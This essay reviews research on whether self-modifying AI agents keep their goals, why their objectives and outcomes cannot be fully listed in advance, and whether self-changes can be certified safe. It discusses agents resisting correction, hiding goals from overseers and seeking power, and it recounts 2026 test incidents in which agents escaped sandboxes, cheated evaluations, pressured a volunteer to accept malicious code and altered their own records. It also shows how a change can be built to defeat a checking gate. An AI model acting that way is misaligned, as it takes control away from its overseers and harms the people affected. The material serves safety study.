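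### Three ways to value a rewritten goal

The argument depends most on its second step, which assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens with and without this assumption.

In their model, the agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it does something in the world and also picks the utility function that it will use from the next step on. It could instead pick a new policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and the results are mostly the same. Each step is worth between 0 and 1. A discount factor, γ, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, the next step counts for 90 percent as much as this one, the step after that for 81 percent, and so on. The most that any future can be worth is then

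1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and its original utility function, *u*₁, equals that reward. The designers want it to look for good moves, but the agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it type a command to set its own utility function to 1 whatever happens on the board.

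Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future. Here *h*₁ is everything that has happened by the end of the first step, *h*₂ is everything by the end of the second, and so on.

A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function that it will have by then:

*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …

A realistic agent scores every step with the utility function that it has now, and takes into account that its future self will act on whatever goal it has been left with:

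*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …

An ignorant agent also uses its current utility function throughout, but it predicts the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions, even after it rewrites itself.

Suppose good chess earns an average reward of 0.5 a step and careless chess earns 0.05. If the agent keeps its goal and plays well, the future is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it sets its utility to 1, it will value every later move equally, so it will play carelessly. Suppose also that it can still make one good move in the step when it rewrites its utility.

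| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of setting utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.95 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because this gives it the maximum score of 10. The realistic agent sees one good move worth 0.5, followed by careless moves that its present goal values at 0.05 each:

0.5 + (0.9 + 0.81 + …) × 0.05 = 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95.

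That is much less than 5, so it does not use the command. Its future self would be perfectly satisfied, but that does not count in favour of the rewrite, because *u*₁ only measures chess rewards.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy in any environment. Afterwards the agent may act only to survive and keep receiving its score, which could make it hard to stop, though it might equally be indifferent to being shut down. An ignorant agent is indifferent between rewriting itself and not doing so, as the tie in the table suggests. Because it has no reason to avoid changes, it might damage its own circuits by accident.

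The theorem about realistic agents is the formal counterpart of Omohundro's argument. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the standard of *u*₁. To prove this by contradiction, suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that would choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some positive probability, so adopting this policy would give it lower expected utility than keeping the old one. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

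Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy makes at most harmless changes to itself, such as a rewrite that speeds up a calculation without affecting behaviour. The stronger result matters to anyone who wants a guarantee, because Hibbard's leaves open the possibility that an agent might just as rationally follow a different policy that does not behave well.

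The theorem's guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The agent must be a perfect optimiser and must know what each change to itself would do. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent can reach by following its policy. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because they define good performance as a high expected score on *u*₁ and a realistic agent maximises that score.

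### A bad goal is just as stable

Suppose the designers mistakenly rewarded the chess agent for capturing pieces instead of winning, and they try to change its utility function once they notice. A realistic agent predicts that it would capture fewer pieces after the change, so it has the same reason to resist the designers as it had to leave the buggy command alone. This argument applies whether or not the goal is a good one. Corrigibility, the property of accepting such a correction, has to come from some other part of the design.

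A similar problem affects agents meant to improve by learning. One proposal is to start an AI system with a rough utility function and update it as the system learns what people want. If the system judges those updates by its initial function, it has a reason to switch the learning off. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected utility, even though exploration could correct mistaken beliefs about the world.

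An agent can also go wrong while its goal stays the same. The chess agent's utility is whatever reward the chess program sends it. The theorem shows that the agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might still rewrite the chess program to send the full reward when it loses. Omohundro describes a similar case, a robot with a counter that records how many games it has won. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can add to the counter directly instead of playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, which is sensible but much easier for chess than for "find a cheaper battery material".

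### Agents that make small mistakes

No real system is a perfect optimiser, but one might hope that a nearly perfect one would be nearly as stable. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this hope can fail badly. They take the model of Everitt and colleagues and let the agent choose actions that fall short of the best by up to a small amount, ε. After *t* steps in which the agent could modify itself, the value it may have lost from then on, compared with an unmodified agent in the same situation, is at worst about

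min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss grows exponentially from 0.01 at the first step to about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45 and the maximum of 10 by step 67.

The cause is the discount factor. A rewrite that has no effect until step 67 and then ruins everything would destroy up to 10 units of value. Because that loss is 66 steps away, the agent counts it today as 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01, which is within the error the model permits. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would reach step 67 with its old goal and count the loss at full value, but an agent that had made the rewrite would no longer care about it.

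Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect optimisation, at least in this model. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this bound doesn't grow with time. This is because the agent keeps acting well on knowledge that is almost correct, and it won't adopt a change that looks worse judged by that knowledge.

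Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and do not predict that real agents will do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody can correct it. Still, a forecaster's guarantee has to cover the worst case, and these results show that an agent can be almost rational without being almost certain to keep its goal.

### Goals that change as understanding grows

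Philosophers have also challenged the argument's assumptions about goals. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls an agent fully autonomous if it can decide its own final goal. Engineers normally use "autonomous" in a weaker sense. A self-driving car finds its own route, but it doesn't decide whether driving is worthwhile. Totschnig argues that full autonomy is possible for an AI system with a general understanding of the world, though not necessarily for one that anyone could build today.

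People seem to be a counterexample to goal preservation, since someone may devote years to a political cause and then give it up for family life. Defenders of goal preservation reply that human motives are a jumble of instincts and social influences, so such a person never had a single final goal, whereas a well-designed machine could have one. It may also seem absurd that a highly intelligent machine would keep making paperclips forever without wondering why. The defenders warn against assuming that a machine would find the same things absurd as people do. Totschnig accepts that both replies have some force, and bases the case against goal preservation on the claim that an agent's goal is not separate from its understanding of the world.

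Part of this claim concerns what a goal means. If a machine trying to maximise the number of paperclips had used up all the paper and everyone who might use a paperclip, would the bent wires it made still be paperclips? The battery agent might face a more ordinary version of the problem if it discovered a cheap way of storing electricity that chemists would not call a battery. The wording of its goal doesn't determine whether this counts as success.

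This seems to me*—*

and perhaps even to defenders of the argument*—*a real gap. An agent can only reject a change by showing that its present goal would suffer, and a goal that is silent about two readings cannot favour either of them. Bostrom notes that an agent whose picture of the world changes may have to translate its old goal into new terms. Defenders could say that a translated goal is still the same goal, but for anyone trying to predict what the agent will do, a surprising translation is about as bad as a new goal.

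Totschnig also argues that understanding affects whether an agent regards a goal as valid, so an agent that learns more about the world might conclude that its goal isn't worth pursuing. Bostrom would answer that intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction and planning, doesn't require an agent to act on such a conclusion. It could understand every argument against making paperclips and keep making them. If some deeper value did lead the agent to stop, a defender could say that this value was its real final goal. That reply preserves the argument but makes it less useful, because designers could no longer learn the agent's final goal by reading the goal they wrote down.

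In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Dennis replies to Totschnig and disagrees with both sides of the debate. Dennis doubts that an agent needs to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. Most people would call a system autonomous if its fixed purpose was to serve humanity and it made paperclips for a while, judged that the world had enough, and moved on to something else.

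But Dennis also rejects the claim that a rational agent will never change its goal. The claim holds only if the agent has a perfect model of the world, which would have to be as complex as the world itself. An agent with an imperfect model may take an action without expecting that it will change the agent's goal. Real systems also take shortcuts, such as accepting the first option that is good enough, and some of these shortcuts could lead an agent to change its goal on purpose.

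This is consistent with the finding that imperfect knowledge doesn't cause growing damage, because the two claims are about different kinds of ignorance. Tětek and colleagues study agents that can be wrong about their surroundings but always know which utility function they are choosing for themselves. Dennis has in mind an agent that doesn't know this. The customer-service agent is closer to Dennis's case, since saving a record of a refund doesn't look like a change of goal. Everitt and colleagues say future work should relax the assumption that an agent knows which utility function it is choosing.

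### When does the agent make its mistake?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that an agent is irrational if it drops its goal. Their argument concerns means-rationality, which requires an agent to take suitable means to its ends but not to have good reasons for those ends.

Suppose the battery agent works hard toward its battery goal on Monday, deletes the goal that night, and does nothing about batteries on Tuesday. By then it no longer has any goal that this neglect could frustrate. Southan and colleagues conclude that the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

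The natural objection is that the agent makes its mistake on Monday night, when it still wants a cheaper battery and deletes the goal despite knowing that this will prevent one. Keeping the goal was a necessary means to getting that battery. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and hold that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails.

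Critics on online forums have answered that this misdescribes what it is to have a goal. They say an agent that wants paperclips wants as many as possible over the whole future, and ranks possible futures by that standard. It therefore gives a low rank to a future in which it stops wanting paperclips and so stops making them, even though its later self won't mind. These critics are in effect describing the realistic agent, which uses its present utility function to score every later step. An agent that cared only about the current step would not have this reason to keep its goal.

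The critics seem right about agents that rank whole futures. Southan and colleagues are right about the narrower claim that having a goal and being good at pursuing it doesn't guarantee that an agent ranks futures this way. They don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. But the idea of goal preservation was attractive because it was supposed to hold for almost any intelligent agent, and it now depends on what kind of preferences the agent has. Experiments are needed to find out whether training tends to produce preferences over whole futures.

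Decision theory offers some support for a weaker claim. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* considers agents whose basic desires are picked at random and finds that rational choice is biased towards preserving those desires. This bias would help someone set odds on whether an agent will keep its final goal, but it wouldn't support a guarantee.

### An AI with a control problem of its own

An agent that wants to keep its goal has a reason to be careful about improving itself. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely before making changes, since a small error in the goal could spoil everything they do afterward. But he also expects them to improve themselves anyway, and to treat any barrier people put in the way as a problem to solve.

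In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans considers an AI system that wants only paperclips and could get more resources by developing a more powerful AI that specialises in gaining power. The old AI might be unable to control the new one, which could then take the resources that the old AI wanted for paperclips. People face the same control problem with AI, and a paperclip-maker that understood it might decide not to create the more powerful system.

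How much restraint this produces depends on how likely the successor is to share the AI's goal and how much the AI could gain or lose. Suppose that the paperclip-maker controls 10 percent of the world's resources, that a successor could control 90 percent, and that the paperclip-maker would get nothing if the successor had a different goal. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should go ahead whenever it thinks the successor is more than about 11 percent likely to share its goal, because 0.11 × 90 is roughly 10. It would therefore hold back only if it seriously doubted that the successor would share its goal. That restraint would disappear if the AI found a reliable way to copy its goal into a better system, and human research on that problem could help it find one.

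The argument also applies only to systems that recognise the danger. Some coding agents and self-training models revised themselves even though doing so made them less safe. Even an AI that refuses to build a successor can do harm with the abilities it already has.

### What a forecaster could rely on

Some risks would stop accumulating if final goals were stable. Say the battery agent has a 1 percent chance of starting with a harmful final goal. If final goals never change, the chance that it has ever had a harmful one is still 1 percent after twenty years. If it instead had a 1 percent chance of acquiring one each year, the total would reach about 18 percent. Stability would also mean that good evidence about the agent's goal in its first year was still good evidence in its tenth.

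That evidence is hard to get. During training, the CoinRun agent behaved exactly as its designers wanted, although it had learned to run right rather than to find coins. A more capable agent that expected people to correct its goal would have a reason to hide that goal, so a long record of good behaviour would be less reassuring than it looks. If the goal turned out to be harmful, the agent would resist correction, and the firm could expect losses year after year.

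Even if the firm knew the system's goal perfectly and the goal never changed, it could not derive a limit on harm from that knowledge. Bostrom stresses that a very intelligent agent may find ways of pursuing its goal that nobody else has thought of. If a machine's goal were always to calculate more digits of pi, a forecaster who knew this could predict that it would look for more computers, but not whose computers it would take or how it would take them.

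## Why the goals and outcomes cannot all be listed beforehand

To price its battery agent properly, the firm would want a list of every goal the agent might pursue and every outcome that might follow, with the probability and cost of each. Nobody can complete such a list, for three reasons. People who write an objective leave out some of what they care about. A system that is better at a job than they are will find ways of doing it that they did not foresee. And nobody thinks of some outcomes until they happen.

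### What an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose objective, or proxy, covers only *J* of the *L* attributes that people value, where *J* is smaller than *L*. People are better off when any one of the *L* attributes rises. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

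Suppose the firm values a battery design at *c* + *s*, where *c* is its cheapness and *s* is its safety. The firm's resources limit it to designs with *c*² + *s*² ≤ 100. The agent's objective includes only cheapness.

| Stage | Cheapness | Safety | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| Best design for the firm | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| Further on | 9.80 | 2.00 | 11.80 |
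| End | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

The agent's score rises at every stage. The firm also gains at first, but after the second row each extra unit of cheapness reduces safety by more than one unit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could still trade some of that attribute for more of something that counts towards its score.

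How bad this is depends on how low the missing attribute can go. In the table, safety stops at zero and the firm ends up only slightly worse off than it started. But suppose safety can go below zero, because a battery can burn down a warehouse, and each further unit of cheapness then lowers safety by two units. If safety cannot fall below −10, the agent ends with a cheapness of 15 and the firm's value is 5. If safety can fall to −100, cheapness reaches 60 and the firm's value is −40.

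Their main theorem generalises this. For any level of value, however low, an agent that fully optimises an incomplete objective will push people's value down to that level or below, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective if and only if, for any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or worse than that level.

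The condition would fail, for example, if the limit were *c* + *s* ≤ 10, because the agent could keep trading safety for cheapness one for one while the firm's value stayed at 10. Such trades are rare in practice, because people usually care more about an attribute as it becomes scarce, or find it harder to produce more of the other.

The proof does not depend on who wrote the objective. An agent that writes its own objective can omit safety as easily as the firm can, and the firm may not find out. But the theorem describes where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes to get there, so a weak agent, or one that people stop early, might do only good.

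The table is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate the turning point in advance and should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems. The example supports the claim that developers cannot locate the turning point. Nobody can calculate that the firm's value peaks at a cheapness of 7.07 without knowing how safety depends on cheapness, and safety is the attribute that nobody wrote down. Maier and colleagues also think that strong optimisation probably leads to severe divergence by default. This claim has less support because it depends on how the objective differs from what people want.

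People could instead watch the results and correct the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can guarantee improvement for a while if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in, and always has an objective built from the attributes that currently matter most. If the agent might be wasteful, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, since it could destroy a great deal of safety to make something slightly cheaper. People can add an attribute to the objective only after noticing that it is missing.

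People often choose something because it is useful for getting something else, and a system that learns its objective from their choices may come to value the useful thing for its own sake. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a slight confusion of this kind leads to severe misalignment.

### Why contracts have gaps too

Employers and customers have always given incomplete instructions to the people they rely on. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward to a contract. A complete contract would specify what each side owes the other in every possible circumstance, but real contracts leave gaps. One might set a price of $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday, without covering what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

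Many of the reasons for these gaps also apply to rewards. Designers cannot imagine every situation, and writing rules for all the ones they can imagine would take too much work. Some of what they care about is hard to put in a form that a learning algorithm can use. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

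Contracts between people work fairly well despite their gaps because law and custom fill many of them. Someone who pays $200 for peas doesn't need to specify that they must be edible. Language models have learned much of this shared understanding from human writing. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and explained why this would be wrong. This is encouraging because nobody had written an exception for tumours, but a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what an agent will do many steps into a difficult task.

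People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose and renegotiate when they know more. Developers do something similar when they release a system and plan to revise its reward. But an agent that acts to preserve its goal may withhold the information that would prompt a revision.

A contract with an agent that sets its own objectives specifies even less than the one between the farmer and the customer, who at least agree that they are trading peas.

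### Predicting the win but not the moves

Even if the firm specified the agent's objective completely, it could not say how the agent would pursue it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses the example of playing against a very strong chess program. You cannot reliably predict its moves, because if you could, you would play as well as it does. But you can be very confident that it will win. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this combination "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

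A more capable chess system is easier to forecast in the ways that matter, because the rules list every legal move and none of them hurts anybody. The battery agent is different because much of the harm it could do depends on its methods. The firm could be almost certain that the agent will find a cheaper battery, and so be confident of its $500,000 benefit, while having little idea whether the agent will find it by running more simulations or by breaking into a competitor's computers.

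The chess forecast also depends on knowing the program's goal. Someone who didn't know whether the program was trying to win, lose or keep the game going as long as possible could not predict the result. If the battery agent can change its final goal, the firm can no longer forecast the benefit or the harm.

### Adding a possibility nobody had thought of

Suppose the firm has assigned probabilities to three things that might happen in a year: the agent finds a cheaper battery, finds nothing useful, or corrupts the codebase. Then an engineer realises that the agent could also publish the firm's trade secrets. What should happen to the old probabilities?

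The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule called "reverse Bayesianism". When someone discovers a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones shrink in proportion to make room for it. This is the reverse of ordinary Bayesian updating, where evidence rules out a possibility and the probabilities of the others grow in proportion so that they still add up to 100 percent.

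| State | Before the discovery | After, if the new state gets 10% | After, if the new state gets 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a cheaper battery | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| Finds nothing useful | 39% | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| Corrupts the codebase | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Publishes trade secrets | not on the list | 10% | 50% |

Both right-hand columns follow the rule, because the first three states keep their ratio of 60 to 39 to 1. The rule determines how to divide the remaining probability among the old states, but not how much to give the new state. The firm has to get that number from evidence or judgement.

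If publishing the secrets would cost $5 million, a 10 percent chance of it raises the firm's expected loss from $100,000 to $590,000, which is more than the $500,000 benefit it hoped for. Before the engineer's discovery, the table had no fourth row, so the firm could not have used reverse Bayesianism to justify setting any money aside.

If the firm added a row for "something not on this list", it would still have no cost to put beside it.

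Keeping the old ratios is not always sensible either. If the engineer noticed that the agent ignores access permissions and inferred that it could publish secrets, the firm should probably also worry more about its codebase, because the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities as well as a source of a new one.

### Would unknown goals lead to the same subgoals?

Perhaps the firm doesn't need to list final goals if most of them lead to similar behaviour. Bostrom's version of this idea, called instrumental convergence, is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include keeping their goals, staying in operation, improving their own abilities and acquiring resources. If he is right, the firm could put "takes computing power without permission" on its list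 even though it can't name the goal behind it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a formal model of the claim about resources. Their model divides the universe into regions where an agent can spend and gather resources. If the agent is indifferent to a region and can extract resources from it at no lasting cost, doing so never makes it worse off. If it can put those resources to good use elsewhere, every best plan exploits the region in some way. An agent that cares about the region may still exploit it. For example, if stripping the region would lose the agent at most 5 units of utility but gain it 6 units elsewhere, it will do so.

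The model shows that an agent with little concern for people is dangerous, which few would dispute. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that under the same mathematics, an agent would move resources towards people if its designers gave the human region enough weight. This is a fair reply for agents whose goals come from careful designers, but it is less reassuring for an agent that chooses its own final goal, because the designers no longer set the weights.

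Thorstad's later paper distinguishes three easily confused claims: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents lacking such concerns or easily overriding them.

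Gallow examines whether agents will pursue whatever would be useful to them. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become one, since the attempt takes years and will probably fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first. Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, except that it tends to favour acts that preserve its desires, leave less to chance or allow more choices later.

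An option that gives an agent more choices later can also put its survival at risk. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Roulette leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires will tend to play.

A reader of Gallow's draft objected that more control over the future would help with the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would gather resources and technology early on. Gallow replied that an early step gains an advantage if it opens up more plans, but such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against it. He didn't know which effect would be stronger. The reader answered that comparing whole plans in pairs hides how many of them start the same way. Suppose that 100 plans are equally likely to be the best and that 90 of them begin with buying computers.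 Comparing any two plans would show no preference between them, but there is a 90 percent chance that the agent starts by buying computers.

A similar counting argument applies to shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open. In a simple case, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, and the three resulting states are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutting down is best in only two of the six possible orders.

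Thorstad tests this argument by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With eight such states and two rooms, all valued differently by the agent, Dreamland contains the best state in 80 percent of the possible rankings. It seems much more likely that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will want than that developers can make agents harmless by giving them access to Dreamland. A real agent acts on the values that its training or its own choices gave it, and those need not resemble a ranking drawn at random.

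Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of convergence. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. An agent with random goals will probably choose an option that lets it do everything another option does and more. But real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose.

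His proof uses a choice like this one, with four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome to 50 percent and leaves each of the others at about 17 percent. An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one should take A, which gives it a 100 percent chance of success instead of 83 percent. An agent that wants only one outcome should take B, which gives it a 50 percent chance instead of 33. To predict the choice, a forecaster has to know something about the agent's goals.

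Tarsney expects convergence to be more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that power would make almost any goal easier to achieve. Convergence may be little help in predicting what an agent will do in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky. The battery agent is in such a world. The firm should still add "takes computing power without permission" to its list, but it cannot use these arguments to estimate how likely that is or how much it would cost.

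### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, developers and a British government institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. The news agency Anadolu describes several cases. Agents in an OpenAI test escaped a sealed environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had escaped three times. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems.

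Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and pressed a real volunteer to accept malicious code into a software project. The volunteer refused, and the agent then altered the record of what it had done. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

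An insurer should not treat 10 runs in 122, or about 8 percent, as a failure rate for ordinary use, because the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, and some of its prompts contained mistakes. Still, some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

People had assigned all of these agents their goals, so the incidents are evidence that agents find unforeseen means, not that they adopt final goals of their own. Stokel-Walker notes that agents don't need an independent agenda to cause damage. Some of the behaviour resembles what instrumental convergence would predict, since agents gained access to other systems and left behind accounts that later agents could use. But those are also ordinary steps in hacking, which was the task.

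Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also points out that the testers asked the systems to hack, and the systems did. She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because similar behaviour has appeared in systems from several developers, even though they have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

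John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, also told Anadolu that he sees such incidents as cases in which a system achieves its objective in a way its operator didn't intend, and that not all of them are evidence of rogue AI. He is suspicious of how AI companies present their own incidents, since a frightening story also advertises a powerful product and may help shape regulation in the company's favour.

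The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the person didn't want. In his best example, which comes from outside the laboratory, an Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class, and it broke into the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's place. Schneier thinks such incidents have become too common to dismiss as publicity. The British institute's report supports him, because the institute has no model to sell. It runs these tests to find dangerous behaviour, and it had not anticipated anything this severe.

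## Can a change be certified safe before it is made?

The firm could install a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each change its battery agent proposes to its own objective, code or memory, rather than predict everything the agent might become. If the gate never let a harmful change through, the agent could safely rewrite itself any number of times. Everitt and colleagues, in their theorem about agents that keep their goals, assumed that the agent knows what each change to itself would do. In practice something has to predict those effects, and mathematicians have proved that no program can do so correctly for every possible change.

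The proofs are sound, but people sometimes draw conclusions from them that don't follow.

### Programs that no checker can predict

A program halts if it eventually stops. For example, a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 halts, while one that keeps adding 1 to a counter runs forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt on that input. Running the program only answers the question if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later.

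Suppose someone had a perfect halting checker. They could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt and halts if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can always tell which are which. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete the customer records. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines. So the firm can easily check that a change touches only one file, but it has no general method for checking what the agent will do with the new file.

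In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) gave an early application of the halting problem to very capable AI. They consider a program that runs another program, *T*, and then harms people. It does harm only if *T* halts, so a perfect harm checker would also be a perfect halting checker, which is impossible.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A locked box that stopped the machine from doing anything would not qualify, although it would keep people safe for as long as it held. They point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, but say that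 computability theory cannot settle the question. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, group this result with Rice's theorem and similar results, and conclude that they rule out 100 percent guarantees of security.

### A change that is good only if the gate rejects it

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a candidate whose behaviour depends on the gate. This is closer to the firm's situation, because an agent that gains from having its changes accepted has a reason to study the gate.

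The current agent is a program *p*, and the proposed replacement is a program *q*. Each has a true score, *J*, which is 1 if the program halts and outputs 1 on a certain test, and 0 otherwise. The replacement is an improvement if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). The gate examines both programs and always either accepts or rejects the change. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

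Suppose that *p* outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now let *q* be the following program:

1. Run the gate on *p* and *q*.
2. If the gate accepts *q*, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects *q*, output 1.

| Gate's decision | Output of *q* | *J*(*q*) | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a change that improves nothing |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected a real improvement |

Therefore, no gate can be both sound and complete. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that there are programs like *q* that can run the gate on their own code.

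The proof works only if the gate always reaches a decision and *q* has enough time to run the gate. If the gate could run forever on *q*, then *q* would never output anything, and the gate would have made no mistake. The proof applies to any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as at least two programs have scores that can be ranked. A better benchmark would not help, because the problem arises even when the gate is designed to track exactly the right thing.

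An easier task for the gate would be to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if the list contains any. Moser and colleagues show that this is also impossible in general. The agent can submit a list made up of copies of itself and one real candidate, which is an improvement only if the gate doesn't pick it.

Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help either. Suppose a randomised gate accepted every improvement with a probability of at least two-thirds, and every other change with a probability of at most one-third. A program could calculate the exact chance that the gate accepts a given change by going through every possible sequence of coin flips, then accept the change if that chance is at least half. That program would be a gate that uses no randomness and is never wrong, which the first proof rules out. So every randomised gate that always halts gets some change wrong more than a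 third of the time.

The firm could also keep the gate's code secret. A change that defeats the gate would still exist, but the agent might not be able to find it. This protection is useful but may weaken over time, because an agent that sees which of its changes pass can learn to predict the gate's decisions.

None of this applies to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program in the required sense. But people wouldn't necessarily judge the changes any better.

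### Will the agent still be safe after its next change?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a system that is safe today will stay safe when it next modifies itself. The model treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into a successor. The theorem concerns whether a program's status stays the same, meaning that it is safe both before and after the step or unsafe both before and after. No algorithm can answer this for every program if three conditions hold:

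- What the successor does depends only on what the current program does, and not on how its code is written.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Whether a program keeps the same safety status is a fact about its behaviour. Some programs keep it, such as the silent program, and others don't, such as a safe program with an unsafe successor. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status will stay the same.

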